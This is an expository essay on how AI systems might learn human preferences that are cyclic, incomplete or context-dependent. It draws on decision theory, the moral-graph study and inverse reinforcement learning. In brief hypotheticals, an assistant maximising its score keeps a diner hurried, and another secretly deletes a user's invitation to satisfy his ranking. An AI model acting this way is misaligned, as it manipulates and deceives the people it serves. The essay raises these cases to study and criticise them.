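A graph can represent preferences over a short list of desserts, but some options vary continuously. For such cases, niplav describes a proposal by Aird and Shovelain (2020) to represent preferences as a vector field over a space of possible situations, with axes such as wealth and security. The arrow at each point shows which change the person would welcome there.

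If a utility function exists, it works like the height of a landscape, and the arrows showing which way a person prefers to move all point uphill. Nobody can walk uphill all the way around a loop and end where they started. But someone who seeks safety once they are rich, lets their wealth decline once they are safe, takes risks once they are poor, and seeks money once they are in danger can go around the same loop repeatedly and welcome every step. Mathematicians call this rotation curl. Helmholtz decomposition separates the rotating part of a vector field from the part that a landscape can represent, and Hodge decomposition does the same for a graph.

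If preferences change smoothly from one situation to the next, the vector field lets a learner estimate them at points between those it has observed. But a learner that keeps only the landscape and drops the rotating part still ignores changes the person would have welcomed.

### Preferences about preferences

Neither cutting arrows nor computing scores uses the diner's own view of the conflict. Armstrong proposes to use it by giving a role to meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing one cared less about sugar. His research agenda, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), leaves most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI system. The system's designers supply the assumptions, the learning method and a process for combining the results into an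 "adequate" utility function.

Suppose the diner's preference for fruit over cake is the weakest of the three but the one they are proudest of, because they want health to count for more. A learner that keeps this preference has to drop one of the other two. The weaker of those is cookies over fruit, and dropping it gives the ranking fruit, cake, cookies. Fruit moves from last place to first, and the diner would probably think this ranking reflects their values more fairly than one based on the strength of their cravings.

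Meta-preferences can also conflict, which creates the same problem one level up. Many are conditional, like wanting to keep a belief unless someone produces a good argument against it. People may also have no meta-preference that applies. The diner may never have wondered whether convenience should outweigh health, and if the system asks, the wording of the question may shape the answer.

Someone may even have a meta-preference for following different tastes at different times. A learner that forces their choices into one ranking would then misrepresent that person's preferences.

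### The case against a complete ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to complete rankings for reasons that have little to do with cycles. They argue that people have "preferential gaps" between some options, where neither is better and the two are not equally good. One example is choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A small sum of money would sway someone who was indifferent between the two, but it would probably not settle this choice.

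The objection applies to niplav's methods because they add preferences as well as removing them. Suppose the options are cake, cookies and fruit, and a person's only known preference is for cake over cookies. The fewest-edits method returns three rankings, with fruit first, second or last. Each includes preferences the person never expressed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system with such a ranking could steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have made up their own minds.

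Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Elliott Thornley's reply to the money-pump argument for complete preferences, which is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation if it never accepts an offer that it likes less than something it has already turned down. This reply applies to incomplete preferences, not cyclic ones. As one alternative, they recommend scoring each option separately on several values. If one option counts as better than another only when it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one, no cycle can arise. Under this rule, the diner's cake, cookies and fruit are unranked, because each is best on one of taste, convenience and health. The learner can still record that the diner prefers ice cream to all three, if ice cream does at least as well on every value.

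Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want a learner to model how people arrive at their preferences. In their three-stage account, a person first evaluates the options by each value, then weighs the values against one another where possible, and finally decides. The diner's cycle arises at the weighing stage, from the majority rule. A method that repairs only the resulting preferences doesn't use the criteria, which could help predict the diner's opinion of a new dessert. But choices alone may not reveal the criteria, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest supplementing the choices with what language models have learned about the meaning of words like "helpful" and "healthy".

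They accept numerical scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade one value against another. Ordering lunch is probably such a task, and a mistake in the diner's ranking does little harm. They are more concerned about general assistants that work across many contexts over a long time. They argue that letting the score depend on the context is not enough if the system tries to maximise its total score over time. If an assistant can earn 10 points for serving a diner in a hurry, who is easy to please, but only 6 for serving a relaxed one, it has an incentive to keep the diner in a hurry.

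They propose a system that ranks outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts and has no preference between sequences, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. For general assistants, they propose replacing the goal of satisfying preferences with the standard of a good assistant, one that avoids unwarranted guesses about how a preference carries over to a new context and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. Such an assistant could tell the diner that their preferences go in a circle and ask what they would like. Asking works well when the diner is present, but it doesn't help an assistant that has to order before the diner arrives.

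### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, compared values within a context instead of comparing options. They define a value as a set of things that a person attends to when making a choice and regards as part of living well, not just as useful for making the choice. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to one of three difficult messages. The messages came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used by the January 6th rioters.

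The participants then read short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. The researchers defined "wiser" to mean that the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with other concerns. If a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow between the two values for that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. In a follow-up question, 89% of participants said their own value was in a fair position.

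The graph contained only one small cycle. This is weak evidence that people's values are free of cycles, because 85 values make 3,570 pairs and most of those pairs had no arrow. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, which may have encouraged participants to agree. However, the method can avoid conflict in ways that a ranking of options cannot, because two values that seem to clash may apply in different contexts, and participants may accept a third value that balances them.

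Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, to find the best value in each context. It passes support along the arrows, so a value gains from being wiser than another value with strong support. PageRank gives every value a score even if there are cycles. But niplav considered it for repairing preferences and rejected it, because it can fail to put the best option first even when there are no cycles. With the usual setting, a value passes on only 85% of its score. If ten values each point only to B, and B points only to C, then B scores slightly higher than C, although participants judged C wiser than B.

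Klingefjord and colleagues say that their process cannot resolve the cycles that remain. They expect these cycles where a question is really about power and one side must lose, and suggest either voting or training separate models for different groups. In their study they ignored every arrow in the one cycle they found, so they didn't have to decide which judgments to overrule.

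## Adding context to the options: how cycles vanish and transitivity becomes empty

A learner can also remove a cycle by changing the list of options, without overruling any of the person's judgments. Philosophers call this re-description the individuation of outcomes. Listing Monday's cake and Saturday's cake separately is one example, but re-description can make sense even when the person's tastes never change.

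Suppose one person picks from two pieces of fruit and another person gets what is left. Given a large apple and an orange, the chooser takes the large apple. Given the orange and a small apple, the chooser takes the orange. But given the large apple and the small one, the chooser politely takes the small one. The three choices form a cycle. People sometimes attribute the example to the economist Amartya Sen, but *Philosophy 4300* (2019), a homework sheet for a university course, credits it to the philosopher Philip Pettit.

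Few people would tell the chooser to stop being polite for the sake of consistency. The chooser likes large apples but doesn't like to take one and leave a companion with a small one. If the description of the large apple includes what the companion gets, an ordinary ranking fits all three choices:

1. the large apple, leaving the orange
2. the orange
3. the small apple
4. the large apple, leaving the small one

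Sen's own examples are simpler. One is Erna's last apple, with a second apple in place of the orange. In another, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's house than stay at home, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the host. Both examples break a related rule, that adding an option should not change a person's choice among the others, but neither is a three-way cycle. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that judging whether a person's choices are consistent requires referring to something outside those choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

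Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, build this into the formal theory without splitting any options. They add a list of the options that a norm forbids taking from particular menus. The person then only has to prefer what they take to the other permitted options. In the fruit example, the list would have one entry, the large apple when the alternative is the small one. The other two choices fit a ranking with the large apple first, then the orange, then the small apple. But they place almost no restriction on what goes on the list, because they offer a method for including norms, not a theory of which norms are good. A learner that wrote the list after seeing the choices could put every rejected option on it, and then no pattern of choices would count as inconsistent.

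### Maurice's holidays

John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991) made the general problem well known through the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't seem cowardly to him, since visiting Rome is cultured.

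Maurice can defend himself by splitting "home" into two options. His ranking, from best to worst, is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that such cases are easy to construct, because they need only two considerations that conflict in some comparisons but not others.

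### The emptiness problem

Broome worried that anyone can use Maurice's defence. If a learner labels every option with the menu it came from, Maurice's three options become six.

| Menu | Takes | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| home, Rome | home (instead of Rome) | Rome (instead of home) |
| Rome, mountaineering | Rome (instead of mountaineering) | mountaineering (instead of Rome) |
| mountaineering, home | mountaineering (instead of home) | home (instead of mountaineering) |

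In a cycle, every option beats one option and loses to another, so it must appear in at least two comparisons. Each of the six labelled options appears in only one, so they cannot form a cycle, whichever option Maurice takes from each menu. It is just as easy to find a utility function for his choices, by assigning 1 to whatever he takes and 0 to whatever he rejects.

The labels remove a strong restriction. Three options make three pairs, and a person can choose from them in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so transitivity excludes a quarter of the possible patterns. With ten options there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which only 3.6 million, roughly one in ten million, fit a ranking. Once every option is labeled with its menu, all 35 trillion patterns satisfy transitivity.

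Filipović shows that not every option needs a label. For a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, it is enough to split A in two. A when the alternative is B then ranks first, followed by B, C, and A when the alternative is C. Maurice split "home" in the same way, but he also gave a reason.

Menu labels still leave one kind of conflict, between choices from the same menu. If Maurice chooses home over Rome in May and Rome over home in June, his choices contradict each other. Adding the month to the labels removes that conflict too.

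### Preferences over complete histories of the world

If we keep adding detail to the options, each one eventually becomes a complete history of the world, including the date, what was on the menu and what the person turned down. The same history can therefore never be an option in two different choices, so no choices could reveal a cycle.

A utility function over histories can fit any behaviour. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which a person always acts as they are actually disposed to act, and 0 to all others. Whatever the person does then has the highest possible utility, even if they repeatedly pay to trade the same three desserts in a cycle. They might still have cyclic preferences among three histories they only imagine, but an observer could discover this only by asking.

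Preferences at this level can still say something about ordinary options. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory in which people have preferences over propositions, such as "Maurice stays at home". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that a proposition can stand for the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and that its desirability is an average over the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If c means that staying at home is cowardly, then for Maurice:

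Des(home) = P(c | home) × Des(home and c) + P(not c | home) × Des(home and not c)

Suppose he values staying home without cowardice at 10, Rome at 6, mountaineering at 4, and staying home with cowardice at 0. If staying home would be cowardly 30% of the time, its average value is 7 and it ranks first. At 50%, its average is 5 and it ranks second, below Rome. At 70%, its average is 3 and it ranks last. On this account, a general preference is an average over contexts, so it holds only while the mix of contexts stays roughly the same. A learner that recorded "prefers home to Rome" in a year without mountaineering invitations would be wrong about a year with many.

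Like any scores, these averages can never form a cycle, but they don't make Maurice's three choices consistent. When someone offers him a choice between home and the mountains, he knows that staying at home on this occasion would be cowardly, so he isn't evaluating "home" on average.

### Broome's two limits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two reactions to the emptiness problem. One is to accept that anyone's preferences can fit the theory, and to use it to organise a description of what people believe and want. This form of description doesn't help a value learner predict or choose, because it fits every possible pattern of choices, though it may suit the learner's task of describing people without grading their rationality. The other reaction is to restrict which differences between outcomes may count.

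Filipović provides a test case for such restrictions. Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative but likes it when the alternative is Renault. A good rule should let Maurice split "home" without letting Herb split "Fiat".

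Broome proposed two rules. Under the first, outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If Herb has no good reason to care what else was for sale, there is only one Fiat option, and his preferences are cyclic. Under the second, Herb can list two Fiat options but must be indifferent between them. His preferences still violate transitivity, because he prefers one Fiat to the Renault, the Renault to the Volkswagen, and the Volkswagen to the other Fiat, which is supposed to be as good as the first.

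Under either rule, Maurice's case depends on whether turning down the mountains to stay at home is actually cowardly. If it is, the cowardice makes the outcome worse, and he may count staying home in that case as a separate option. Broome used this to attack a view, going back to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and people are irrational only when their preferences conflict. Someone who holds that view cannot accept a rule that forbids Herb to care about something. But Broome argued that without such a rule, preferences can never conflict.

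Broome's rules require someone to list the acceptable reasons, and it is hard to say what counts as a good reason. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice worries he would feel silly if he refused a mountain trip and then stayed at home watching a documentary about mountains. If that feeling is a good reason, it is hard to explain why Herb's hatred isn't, since each is a bad feeling about a rejected alternative. If it isn't a good reason, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore something that would spoil his week.

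### Dreier's test

James Dreier tried to avoid such a list by asking what the person cares about, in this case whether Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying home because of how that choice relates to the alternative. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or noticed and didn't care, Dreier considers them irrational.

To apply the test, Maurice has to compare options he could never choose between. His ranking of four options contains six pairs, but only three are real choices. For example, he can never choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", because the alternative to home would then be mountaineering. Dreier thinks Maurice can still imagine staying at home without the cowardice and say whether he would like it better than the mountains. Once the option is split, his preferences are transitive if and only if he would like it better.

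This is a real constraint, and a system could apply it by asking questions. But Herb satisfies it, because he can sincerely say that he prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. Filipović objects that adding such statements doesn't make Herb's choices look any less circular.

The test can also fail people who have good reasons. In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), a reply to Broome, Mamou invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice but loves skiing. She chooses home over Rome because a trip to Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Asked Maurice's question, she says she prefers the mountains to home, whatever the alternative to home was. She fails because her reason concerns Rome, which the question about home does not cover.

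Dreier could reply that the test should cover every relation between the options. Three options with full menu labels would then require 15 comparisons, 12 of them imaginary. Ten options would require 4,005 comparisons, 3,960 of them imaginary. Mamou considers it implausible to expect anyone to make all these comparisons before their preferences count as rational. People would also soon stop using a system that asked them even a small fraction of these questions.

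### Describing options by their properties

Pettit's *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991) starts from the idea that people want things because of their properties. According to Johanna Thoma's handbook chapter on decision theory, his rule is that two outcomes are different if they differ in some quality the person cares about, where caring means more than having a preference between those outcomes. Maurice cares about not being a coward, whereas Herb says he cares only about returns. The return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on what else Herb could have bought, so Pettit's rule keeps "Fiat" as a single option.

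Thoma points out that rules like Pettit's and Broome's can produce coarser descriptions than Dreier's, and that the axioms of decision theory rule out more when the descriptions are coarser. Properties are also useful to a learner because many choices can share the same property, such as cowardice. If Maurice really wants to avoid cowardice, he should also be reluctant to refuse a parachute jump and go home, and a learner could check whether he is. The label "home (instead of mountaineering)" doesn't allow this check, because it has no implications for parachute jumps.

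The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a framework by Dietrich and List that can represent these distinctions. An option can have properties of its own, such as an apple's size, and relational properties, such as being the largest piece of fruit on offer. The context can have properties too. A modeller can then state explicitly which properties are legitimate reasons for a preference, but the framework doesn't determine which ones are.

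Herb can also satisfy Pettit's rule. In a later version of Filipović's story, Herb believes that Italian car shares do worse when they are up against German ones, because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This belief is absurd, but it is about expected return, which he does care about. A rule that depends only on what he cares about will therefore let him split "Fiat".

### Leaving the description to the person

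Mamou himself replies to Broome that the emptiness problem lies outside decision theory. Anyone who applies the theory assumes that the description of the options includes everything the person cares about. Maurice may list three options or four, but he can't claim that both lists are complete. His preferences are irrational if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. Mamou thinks that a separate theory of representation, which does not yet exist, should determine which list is complete.

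This prevents Maurice from changing his description halfway through an argument, but it doesn't exclude Herb, who cares whether Volkswagen is the alternative and would put that in his description from the start. Filipović gives a general reason to expect cases like Herb's. If the same interests determine how a person both divides up and ranks the options, then whenever an option has two places in the ranking, the person will also have grounds for calling it two options. In an earlier paper, *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (2023), Filipović adds that Mamou's answer also clashes with the money-pump argument. A travel agent who sells Maurice one exchange after another deals in trips, and doesn't care how Maurice describes them.

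José Luis Bermúdez goes further and allows a person to rank the same outcome differently under two descriptions, even when they know it is the same outcome. *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* (Dohrn, 2024) discusses Bermúdez's example of Macbeth, who prefers fulfilling his duty to King Duncan to murdering him, but prefers bravely taking the throne to backing out. Bermúdez requires that the descriptions not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. This would rule out the Herb who has a theory about the war, but not the Herb who just hates buying a Fiat when he could have a Volkswagen.

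Dohrn doubts that Macbeth has both preferences. Macbeth kills Duncan, which is good evidence that he preferred to. His horror at the murder could be a wish that he overruled or a sign that he later changed his mind. Dohrn also warns against writing the preference into the description of an option, because the description then no longer explains anything. This warning applies to Herb, since "Fiat when I hate the idea of Fiat" restates his choice.

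### Letting some cycles stand

Filipović gives up the search for a rule and proposes describing options coarsely, as things a person can choose or exchange whatever the alternatives are. Staying at home is then one option. A person's preferences may take account of where something came from, such as whether $100 was a gift or stolen, but not of what else was available. Maurice's preferences are cyclic on this view, and Filipović concludes that cyclic preferences are sometimes rational. Baumann reaches the same conclusion from the example of Fred's lunch, and Anand (1993), in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, also denies that rationality always requires transitivity.

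The proposal keeps transitivity meaningful, since coarse preferences can violate it, and it does not count Maurice as irrational. But someone has to specify where transitivity applies. Filipović suggests judging methods of choice by how well they perform in a given environment, and offers Maurice the rule of taking the first acceptable option. This rule works when Maurice chooses his own holiday, but if an assistant used it on his behalf, whoever made the first acceptable offer would decide where he goes. Judging how well a rule performs also requires some measure of a good result, which is what is in dispute for Maurice's holidays.

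Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, defends a compromise. He treats "better than" as relative to the menu of available options, and requires transitivity only within a single menu. If home, Rome and the mountains are all available, Maurice must rank all three, but that ranking doesn't have to match his choices from smaller menus. This guarantees that every finite menu contains at least one option that no other option beats, which is what an assistant needs to act.

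Once context is part of each option, choices from one menu no longer support inferences about choices from another. Handfield thinks philosophers have overrated such inferences. That may be true for a person who can judge each new menu afresh, but a system that learns from past choices depends on them. Handfield also warns that if value depends on the menu, the same two options might swap places in the ranking when a third is added. His requirement is also hard to test from behaviour, because a person who picks one item from a menu shows only which option they rank first. To find out whether the other options are ordered too, someone would have to ask for a full ranking.

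### Deciding which contexts count

If the holidays and the shares are replaced with letters, Maurice and Herb both choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Any rule that allows Maurice's cycle but not Herb's must therefore use something besides their choices: what the two men say about their reasons, what a learner knows about cowardice and car shares, or a designer's view of which reasons are good.

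Observing more of a person's choices would help to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that descriptions of options could be limited empirically, by trading fit against simplicity across all of a person's preferences. If one concern about cowardice explains Maurice's behaviour in twenty different situations, a learner has grounds to include it, but a separate label for every menu is about as complicated as the record of choices it is meant to explain.

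But this method finds the contexts that affect choices, which aren't always the ones that should affect them. Mamou discusses a well-known problem in which people tend to prefer a safe medical programme when the options are described by how many people will be saved, and a risky one when they are described by how many will die. A learner could predict many choices by treating the wording as part of the option. Whether it should then give people different programmes for different wordings depends on what they value. Someone who says that only the number of survivors matters will answer no, and the experiment can't show that they are right.

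The answer affects what a system does. Suppose an assistant is planning Maurice's week, all three options are available, and he would still feel like a coward if he stayed at home. If the assistant counts that feeling, it ranks Rome first and home last, and books Rome. If it treats the feeling as irrelevant, it ranks home first and books nothing. A third assistant might take his full ranking literally, in which the best outcome is staying at home without having refused the mountains. It could bring this about by deleting the invitation before he sees it.

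## What a learner can infer from general and from context-dependent records

An assistant that ignores Maurice's fear of cowardice finds that his preferences form a cycle, while one that labels every option with its menu finds that he always gets what he likes best. *[Rough notes, BAIS] Human values and cyclical preferences* treats the first result as underfitting and the second as overfitting. In statistics, a model underfits when it is too simple to capture a real pattern, and overfits when it is so detailed that it also fits accidents in the data.

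A learner whose records are too general will underestimate how rational people are, because choices that made sense at the time look like contradictions. If the records are too specific, it will overestimate how rational they are, because mistakes look like preferences. For example, if the diner points at the wrong line of the menu and gets fruit, a learner with every detail of the occasion would infer that the diner wanted fruit in exactly those circumstances.

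### Known biases as a limit on detail

The notes propose a test for whether records have become too specific. The many biases that psychologists have catalogued should still be detectable in the preferences a learner infers. If they have disappeared, the added detail has explained them away, and the learner should use a more general description.

The example is scope neglect, the tendency to value saving a large number of birds hardly more than saving a small number. This is a mistake if the person wants to save as many birds as possible, but not if they want the most pleasure from saving birds at the least cost, since rescuing 1,000 birds may feel about as good as rescuing 100,000. The second description of what they want fits people's behaviour better, but the notes use the first because people widely regard scope neglect as a bias. The notes compare human values to a software specification,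 and the brain to a program that implements it with bugs.

The learner would run two searches. One would start from the most general description and add detail, while the other would start from the most detailed description and remove detail. Each search would stop when the inferred preferences contain all the known biases. According to the notes, the right description lies somewhere between the two results.

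The test rejects a record that labels every choice with its full context, because such a record contains no inconsistencies. But the test needs a list of biases, and we cannot infer one from a person's choices. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model scope neglect by passing a person's true reward r through a curve such as log(1 + r), which makes 100,000 birds count only 1.7 times as much as 1,000. They note that this person behaves exactly like a rational person whose true reward is the curve's output.

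People also disagree about what belongs on the list. The notes include the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries in which many people break the standard rules of expected utility. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) cites a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to this problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Generality also has more than one dimension. A description can be general about birds and specific about dates, so passing the test on birds doesn't show that the learner was right to record the day of the week.

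### Counting the comparisons

Suppose a learner records ten yes-or-no features of each dessert choice, such as whether the diner is in a hurry, has company or has eaten sweets all week. Ten features make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts. Three desserts make three pairs, so a complete record needs 3,072 comparisons. At one new comparison a day, collecting them would take more than eight years, and each additional feature doubles the number of comparisons. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the same growth in the models that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from behaviour over time. If each of d variables can take N values, the model has Nᵈ possible states.

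The learner needs far fewer numbers if it assumes that each feature shifts each dessert's score by a fixed amount. Each dessert then has one basic score and ten shifts, which makes 33 numbers for three desserts. Only differences between scores affect the choice, so the learner can fix fruit's score at zero and learn 11 numbers each for cake and cookies, or 22 in total.

The table shows this for two of the features. Being in a hurry lowers the score for cake by 3 and raises the score for cookies by 1, while a week of sweets lowers both scores by 3. The first three rows reproduce the diner's rankings for Monday, Wednesday and Saturday. The diner has never made a choice in the fourth context.

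| Context | Cake | Cookies | Fruit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 0 | cake |
| In a hurry | −1 | 2 | 0 | cookies |
| After a week of sweets | −1 | −2 | 0 | fruit |
| In a hurry after a week of sweets | −4 | −1 | 0 | fruit |

A general record of the diner's three rankings ranks the desserts equally, so it predicts that the diner has a 50% chance of choosing either of any two desserts in the fourth context. The complete context-dependent record has no entry for that context, so it predicts nothing. Only the model with fixed shifts makes a definite prediction.

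That prediction depends on how strong the preferences are. If being in a hurry raised the score for cookies by 5, the first three rankings would stay the same, but cookies would come first in the fourth context, with a score of 3. The learner could distinguish the two cases by how often the diner makes each choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a hurried diner takes cookies over fruit 88% of the time if cookies lead by 2, and 99.8% of the time if they lead by 6. The learner would need dozens of hurried choices to tell these rates apart.

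Fixed shifts also rule out interactions between features. Suppose the diner, choosing between cake and fruit, orders whichever one a friend didn't, so that they can share, but orders the same one as a client, to be polite. No set of fixed shifts fits all four choices. Cake's lead over fruit when a friend has ordered cake, plus its lead when a client has ordered fruit, would have to equal the sum of its leads in the other two cases. But the diner chooses fruit in the first two cases and cake in the other two, so the first sum is negative and the second is positive.

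Letting every pair of features interact adds 90 numbers, for a total of 112. Letting all ten features interact freely requires 2,048 numbers, two for each context. The complete record has 3,072 entries because it also allows for cycles within a context. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that comparisons determine differences in score only over the range of options that people compared. Predictions beyond that range come from the model's assumptions.

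Data on choices between gambles suggest that simple assumptions can be worth some loss of accuracy. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) used data from 44 groups of participants who had stated the sure sum they considered as good as a given lottery. They compared economic models with one to four adjustable numbers to flexible machine-learning methods such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. When they trained and tested the models on the same group, the flexible methods did better in 38 of the 44 groups, but the best economic model's error was on average only 6% higher than the random forest's.

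The economic models were more reliable when Andrews and colleagues trained models on one group and tested them on another. They divided each error by the lowest error any of their models achieved when fitted to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory, the economic model with four parameters, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The difference disappeared when the groups had seen the same lotteries, so the flexible methods seem to have had trouble with unfamiliar options rather than unfamiliar people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review of this research, says further studies need to establish how widely the result holds.

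### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

Even a learner that predicts every choice correctly may not know what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what happens, and a planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The planner turns R into the person's policy π, which is what they would do in every possible situation, so p(R) = π. A learner that knows π still has to work out p and R.

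Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function at all is compatible with any policy. The proof is short, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and simply produces π. For a diner who regularly takes cake, four of the possible explanations are:

| What the diner wants | How the diner chooses | What a system serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| cake | picks what they want | serve cake |
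| nothing in particular | follows fixed habits | anything |
| to do exactly what they already do | picks what they want | keep the diner's behaviour as it is |
| to avoid cake | always picks what they want least | never serve cake |

Choosing the simplest explanation gives a learner almost no reason to favour a person's values over their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to generate π, and a few extra lines can turn a program for π into the second or third explanation. Both are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. The fourth explanation is the first with the signs of both the planner and the reward function reversed, so its program is only slightly longer than the first's.

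They also conjecture that an explanation most people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest ones. A full account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But a long explanation can still be the shortest one that produces such complicated behaviour. If human behaviour comes from goals and a biased planner, the reasonable explanation might be the simplest. Even then, it would be only a few lines of code shorter than the others, which is a weak basis for confidence about what someone wants.

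Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour, so that no further observation of the person will favour either, but a system that acts on one may do something very different from a system that acts on the other. A comment on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. They may want the coffee, or they may wish they could wake up without it. Physics doesn't have this problem when two theories give the same predictions. In the post, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as Einstein's equations predict, and nobody needs to rule the angels out. Armstrong says in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict what people will do.

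Adding context doesn't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, and a situation can include the person's whole history. A more detailed record only brings the learner closer to that knowledge. The third explanation in the table is essentially the utility function over complete histories that fits any behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake.

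Some of the missing information might come from observing how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Someone who could see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. But they would first have to know which part of her thinking represents the cards, which is a hard problem for anyone who, like Worley, hopes to replace preferences with the brain's decision process.

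### Assuming a model of human error

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) supplies the missing assumptions by specifying in advance what kinds of mistakes people make. Its method considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how randomly they choose and how heavily they discount the future. It then uses Bayesian inference to find which of these people would be most likely to act as the observed person did.

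The main mistake that people make in their model is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d minutes away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Suppose k is 1, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, and a donut is worth 6. The café is four minutes away, and the donut shop is on the way, three minutes from the start. At the start, the café counts for 10/5 = 2 and the donut for 6/4 = 1.5, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for 6 and the café, still a minute away, for 10/2 = 5, so the person goes in and has a donut.

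In one test, a simulated person went to a donut shop on two trips and to a café on one, taking a longer route that avoided the donut shop. A learner that treats mistakes as random noise infers that this person prefers donuts. The method of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% also judged that the person preferred the café.

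That is weak support for the method because, with a seven-point margin of error, the true figure could be below half. The figure also measures agreement with human judgment, which may be wrong, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such methods. Their other experiments give clearer evidence that people reason about temptation. When 120 participants already had reason to think someone liked the café, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for a stop at the donut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for a detour.

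A context-dependent record could describe the same trips without attributing any mistakes to the person, by listing a preference for the café from a distance and for donuts at the door. Evans and colleagues get a different answer because they assume that the undiscounted values are the person's real preferences. Most people would probably accept that assumption in this case, but it does not come from the data.

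How well a learner infers a person's reward function depends heavily on whether it assumes the right type of mistake. Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people, because nobody can check the answer against a real person's true reward function. A learner that treated systematic bias as random error sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough to get much better results, even if the learner misjudged how strong the bias was.

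Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, provided the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, a rational driver merged the same way whether or not they liked speed, but a short-sighted driver who liked speed tried to overtake, which revealed the preference.

The danger from a slightly wrong model of a person depends on the kind of error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that a small, specially constructed bias can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also identify conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had, and in the worst case it then learns the opposite of what the person wants.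 *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys the product in the flashier package because they had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

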